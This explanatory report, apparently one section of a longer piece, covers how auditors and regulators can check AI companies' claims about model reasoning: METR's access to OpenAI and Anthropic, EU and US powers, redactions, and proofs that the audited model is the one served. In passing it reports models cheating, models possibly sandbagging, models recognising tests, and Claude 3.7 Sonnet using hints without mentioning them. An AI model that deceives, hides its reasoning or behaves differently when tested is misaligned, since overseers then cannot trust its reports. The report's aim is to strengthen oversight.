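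A company can protect itself by making its claims vague. Outsiders could disprove "mentions at least 90% of planted hints", but almost any result could fit "generally gives us a window". If the company withholds the reasoning, outsiders can't check even the precise claim. The hint test has been public since 2023 and costs little to run, so a company that wanted outsiders to believe its claims about faithfulness could name a score in advance and let them read enough of the reasoning to test it.

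## What regulators and auditors can demand beyond the public interface

A company that hides its model's reasoning from customers can still show it to an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the evaluator METR access that ordinary customers don't get.

### Between an ordinary account and the weights

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could examine the model's reasoning for itself, and it had an AI system review that reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident in its results, though METR had to take the answers largely on trust.

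Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR also had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered. METR said its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports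 that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

Each type of access would help with different claims about reasoning, and each still requires some trust in the company:

| Access | What an auditor could check | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered reasoning text | Whether the summaries match it and whether it mentions planted hints | The text is complete |
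| Internal logs | Which model answered, how many tokens it wrote and what the monitors flagged | The logs are genuine |
| Training records | Whether any reward depended on the reasoning text | No records are missing |
| Staff interviews | What the records mean and where else to look | The staff are candid |
| Supervised tests on company machines | How the model behaves with its safeguards or number of loops changed | Customers get the same model |

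*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. It calls for white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training methods, data and the company's own test results.

One argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights is that prompts are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including one that triggers the failure. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a failure, and can retrain a copy to see whether an ability that seemed absent was only suppressed. Even when a black-box test finds a failure, it reveals little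 about the cause, so the auditor can't tell whether a fix has removed the problem or just hidden it on the tested prompts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any design and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' conclusion, since the minimum may still be too little. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, which is harder to accept now that models often identify inputs as likely tests.

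### Why companies limit access

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Weights need the most protection, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Raw reasoning text is less dangerous to share in small amounts, but competitors could use a large collection of it to train their own models.

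Casper and colleagues thought companies could manage most of these risks. An auditor could run white-box tests through a controlled interface without downloading the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Legal duties of confidentiality could address the remaining risks, as they do for financial auditors.

These safeguards protect weights better than ideas. They can stop an auditor from leaving with hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but an auditor who learns that a model runs its layers three times will remember it. A company therefore has some reason to worry that auditors will take what they learn to their next employer. That is a good argument for restricting what auditors may publish and where they may work next, but a weaker one for withholding the architecture from them altogether.

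### What EU law can reach

The EU's AI Act provides the clearest legal route to a closed model's architecture. Companies that sell such models in the EU must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for. The Commission can therefore ask OpenAI for a model's parameter count, which outsiders have tried to infer from the model's knowledge of obscure facts and its price.

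Article 91 also lets the Commission request any other information it needs to assess whether a company is complying. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or hidden reasoning, though the wording seems broad enough to cover both.

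Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information, such as lies about a model's architecture.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter. Signatories send the AI Office a model report with a high-level description of the model's architecture and training. They are also supposed to report developments that could change the wider risks from AI, such as new architectures and chains of thought that are harder to read. If Astra is looped, OpenAI's report to the AI Office should probably cover both.

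However, the company writes the model report and doesn't have to publish it in full. Under the code, the company should provide random samples of inputs and outputs from its evaluations, which the AI Office can compare with the company's account. A few samples can expose an obviously false description of the model's reasoning, but they can't show how often the reasoning omits something important.

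### American tests, pledges and subpoenas

The US relies more on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules.

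The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but companies may not feel free to refuse. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers see the models' architecture or full reasoning, or only their answers.

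The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, adds a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. How much an auditor sees will probably depend on its contract with the company.

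The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over evidence. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Because the FTC polices deceptive practices, it could plausibly ask for internal evidence about a misleading claim of reasoning transparency. Neither report describes a demand for architecture details or reasoning text.

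| Power or commitment | Architecture | Reasoning text | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for documents | Yes, including parameter count | Only if needed to assess compliance | Company records, with fines for misleading ones |
| EU model report | High-level description | Changes in legibility, perhaps some samples | Company statements |
| EU evaluation | Probably | Probably | Tests by the Commission or its experts |
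| US early access | Not public | Not public | Government tests |
| White House accord | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Auditors' work and company records |
| FTC subpoenas | If relevant to the investigation | If relevant to the investigation | Company documents and testimony |

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of what deep access can achieve, though it concerns how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, not how readable their reasoning is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

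METR had access to Anthropic's data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called this access unprecedented (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But it did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

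METR's main public measure was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. It compared how fast the score had risen in two periods:

acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 / yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking the other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

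Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. The internal data included scores for later unreleased models, which made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR could also place each model on the timeline by the day most employees gained access to it, a date outsiders wouldn't know for a model that Anthropic never released.

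Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

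An earlier review also shows why an auditor should examine a company's evidence as well as its conclusion. METR (2026) agreed in May that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey question as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

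### What readers couldn't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore debate the benchmark calculation, but they can't see much of the evidence METR used to judge whether the acceleration would continue.

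Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Readers can't tell whether each redaction was necessary without seeing the removed text, though the explanation is plausible, particularly for a safety-minded company that doesn't want competitors to go faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests that redactions don't have to be this heavy. In it, METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

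Anthropic could also limit what METR investigated. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, and also that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A regulator with legal powers is less likely to have this problem.

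An audit of reasoning transparency might run into the same problem. The auditor could read the training records and conclude that Anthropic or OpenAI never rewarded a model for clean-looking reasoning, but the company could redact details of the reward system and architecture. Readers would have an independent judgement, which is much better than the company's word alone, but they couldn't check it. Some useful results would probably need fewer redactions. An auditor could publish the share of summaries that left out an important step, for example, without publishing the reasoning itself.

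### Secure hardware

An auditor who has tested a model still needs to know whether customers get the same one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) identifies checking this as a promising use for technical proofs, because an evaluation may no longer apply after a company modifies the model. Such proofs could replace statistical tests for substitution, which often miss a provider that switches models only occasionally.

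The provider could run the model in a trusted execution environment, the same kind of protected hardware that could sign token counts. The hardware computes a hash of the program it has loaded, and the program can do the same for the model's weights. The chip then signs the hashes with a built-in secret key. An auditor checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights to make this comparison, but must trust the manufacturer and know that the approved program does what the company describes.

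Cai and colleagues note that secure hardware slows a model much less than cryptographic proofs do but depends on particular infrastructure. In 2024 a benchmark by Phala, a company that sells such services, found a slowdown below 7% on Nvidia's H100 chip for most typical language-model queries. That figure is two years old, and large models spread over many chips may behave differently. A more serious limit, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, is that the protection Nvidia declares for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more when the suspect is the provider, which has physical access to the machines, than when the threat is an outside hacker.

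### Cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, auditors don't have to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short piece of data that binds the provider to them without revealing them. The provider then produces a proof for each answer, showing that the committed model generated it. Checking the proof is much faster than creating it, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

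In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running a language model normally. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve. The researchers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

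| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Creating proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Storing the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times per chip, or 94 under the heaviest load tested |

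If renting an H100 costs, say, $3 an hour, proving a million tokens would cost about $7.60. At an overhead of 72 times, serving them without proofs would cost about 11 cents. Few customers would pay that much extra for all their answers, but an auditor needs proofs of only some of them. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing cost.

Random checks could work well against occasional substitution. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for 10% of requests. If an auditor picks 30 answers at random and demands proofs, the chance that at least one came from the substitute is:

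1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

For spot checks to work, the provider would have to record its answers in a form it can't change before learning which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise it could run the genuine model only for the selected requests. A proof that also covered the hidden reasoning could, in principle, show how many reasoning tokens the model produced.

FlashProve is still a prototype. The team proved the protocol's security properties in the proof assistant Lean, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to check that by hand. Most systems of this kind also require the checker to know the model's architecture, though the weights stay secret. That is no problem for an open model like Maverick, but OpenAI might have to show an auditor Astra's architecture before proving anything about its answers.

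Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can both link an answer, and potentially the reasoning before it, to a particular set of weights, but neither can show that the reasoning is faithful. If Anthropic had produced a cryptographic proof for every output in its 2025 hint experiment, the proofs would have been just as valid for the 75% of cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint without mentioning it.
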